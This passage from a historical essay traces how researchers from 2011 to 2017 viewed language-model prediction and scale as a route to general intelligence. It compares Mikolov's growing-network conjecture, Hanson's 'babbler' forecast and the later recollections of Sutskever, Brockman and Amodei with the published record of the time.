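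They also distrusted good scores on held-out data. Suppose a machine must repeat any sequence of symbols. A table of every training example will appear to have learned the task if the test examples are similar enough, but it contains no general rule for repeating a sequence and would have to be infinitely large to handle every case. They therefore wanted to measure how few attempts a machine needs to master a new task. The same objection applies to the One Billion Word benchmark, where a language model can improve its score by storing more of the news.

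Mikolov and colleagues considered a fixed network with "immensely large capacity" but preferred a system that adds new parts as it learns. Each new part would connect to the parts it grew from, and they thought this structure would help the system learn. They were unsure whether a large fixed network could develop a similar structure. They called their preference a conjecture and presented no design for the growing system and no experiment comparing the two.

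The conjecture has not held up well. They wrote that a speech recognizer would never translate speech just because someone told it to, since a programmer would have to add the missing parts. That was true of systems in 2015, but the first systems to take on a wide range of new tasks from instructions or a few examples were large fixed networks such as GPT-3, which had learned by predicting text. The emphasis on rewards held up better, because developers later added reinforcement learning after the prediction stage. The complaint about slow learning still applied to GPT-3's training.

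The paper called current methods "far from adequate" and predicted that machines competitive with humans would take years, if not decades. It described any discussion of whether such machines would be friendly as premature. Its writers took general machine intelligence seriously as a goal and knew the perplexity results well. They had considered making networks larger, and they gave reasons for preferring something else.

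### Babblers and progress charts

In *Better Babblers*, a 2017 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson predicted that better statistics and machine learning would slowly make machines better at "babbling", meaning talk that follows familiar patterns and may entertain or comfort, but seldom contains deep insight. His example of what shallow patterns can achieve was Eliza, a chatbot from the 1960s. Eliza followed hand-written rules rather than learning from text, but it shows that people can find very simple replies convincing.

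Hanson inferred from this that machines would imitate poor student essays, so schools would have to work harder to stop weak students from using them. He also expected people to avoid simple, predictable small talk to distinguish themselves from machines. The prediction about essays came true within six years, though by then machines could write good essays too.

The same perplexity scores were compatible with both Hanson's view and the 2011 paper's, which differed on whether further gains would bring more than better babbling. The recurrent networks of 2017 could not settle the disagreement, because they wrote fluent sentences that often made little sense, as one would expect on either view from a model that still has shallow patterns to learn.

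In June 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights organization, began publishing charts of progress in AI. They covered perplexity on the Penn Treebank and bits per character on the Hutter Prize text, as well as measures from fields such as image recognition and games. The charts show that some outside observers regarded prediction scores as a sign of progress in AI, not only as a technical detail of speech recognition. But perplexity was one of dozens of measures, and its inclusion doesn't show that anyone considered it more important than the others. The Penn Treebank was also poorly suited to studying scale.

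### What participants remembered later

After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, several people who had worked on neural networks in this period described what they had believed at the time. These recollections come from people whose approach succeeded, and interviewers have less reason to seek out researchers who were as committed to ideas that failed.

In a public conversation in March 2023, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, recalled believing in the company's early days that compressing data very well would lead a network to learn from it without labels. He said the sentiment unit confirmed this idea. The 2011 paper by Sutskever, Martens and Hinton supports his account of the early belief, since it had already connected compression with understanding. In December 2014 he also concluded a conference talk on translation by saying that a very big network with a large dataset was guaranteed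 to succeed. At that time, though, success meant good results on a task for which the network had training examples.

Greg Brockman, another co-founder of OpenAI, gave a similar account in a talk in April 2023. He recalled that the sentiment result was the first time the company had seen meaning emerge from a process that might have learned only grammar, and that it then knew it had to scale the method up. OpenAI's 2017 post, which Brockman and Sutskever both signed, confirms that they were surprised and believed the effect was general, but not that they were certain about scaling. It says that larger networks "may further improve" the results, alongside other suggestions unrelated to size.

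Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, recalled in a 2024 interview that while working on speech recognition at Baidu in 2014 he had noticed that larger networks, more data and longer training all helped. A 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, cited by Hestness and colleagues, supports the part about speech. In it, the word error rate of a network with 68 million parameters fell along a power law as the training data grew. Amodei said he had wondered whether the benefit of scale was peculiar to speech until he saw the results of GPT-1, OpenAI's first transformer language model. By his account, then, the falling perplexity of recurrent networks had not convinced him that scale would also help with language.

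The recollections and the documents agree that a few people connected prediction, scale and understanding before there was strong evidence for the connection. They differ mainly in tone, because the researchers presented the connection as a possibility in 2017 but later remembered it as something they had known.

### Beliefs that left no record

A research paper is an unreliable guide to its authors' private expectations. Reviewers judge whether the experiments support the conclusions, so speculation about general intelligence could only have made a benchmark paper harder to publish. According to Mikolov and colleagues, he had been discussing an early version of the roadmap, a plan for building an intelligent machine, with research groups since 2013, the year he co-wrote the One Billion Word paper. That paper contains no hint of the plan. Other researchers may have had equally large ambitions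 for language models and kept them out of their papers.

The same conventions can make a paper sound more ambitious than its authors are. An introduction has to explain why the subject matters, so a phrase such as "crucial towards language understanding" may be little more than a customary justification. A company's blog post has a different audience and different incentives. Radford and colleagues wrote their paper for other researchers and mostly discussed representations of text. In OpenAI's blog post for a wider public, the same three researchers and two colleagues extended the idea to video and called it general.

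The bolder statements also came from a small group of connected researchers, so they are not independent signs that opinion changed across the field. Sutskever co-wrote both the 2011 and 2017 papers, and Jozefowicz and colleagues thanked him for discussions in 2016. Rafal Jozefowicz moved from Google to OpenAI and worked on the sentiment network.

The amount of computation an organization used is also evidence of how much it expected from larger networks. OpenAI's sentiment network trained for a month on four GPUs, or about a third of a GPU-year. Google's best single LSTM had taken 1.8 GPU-years, and Baidu's experiments in all four fields took about 50. OpenAI thus published the boldest claim but used the least computation. These figures are hard to compare, because the GPUs differed and the first two figures cover only the final training run, while Baidu's covers a whole research program.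 They also exclude any computation OpenAI was planning to use next. Even so, nothing in the published runs suggests that in early 2017 any of the three organizations was already devoting large amounts of computation to larger language models as a route to general intelligence.
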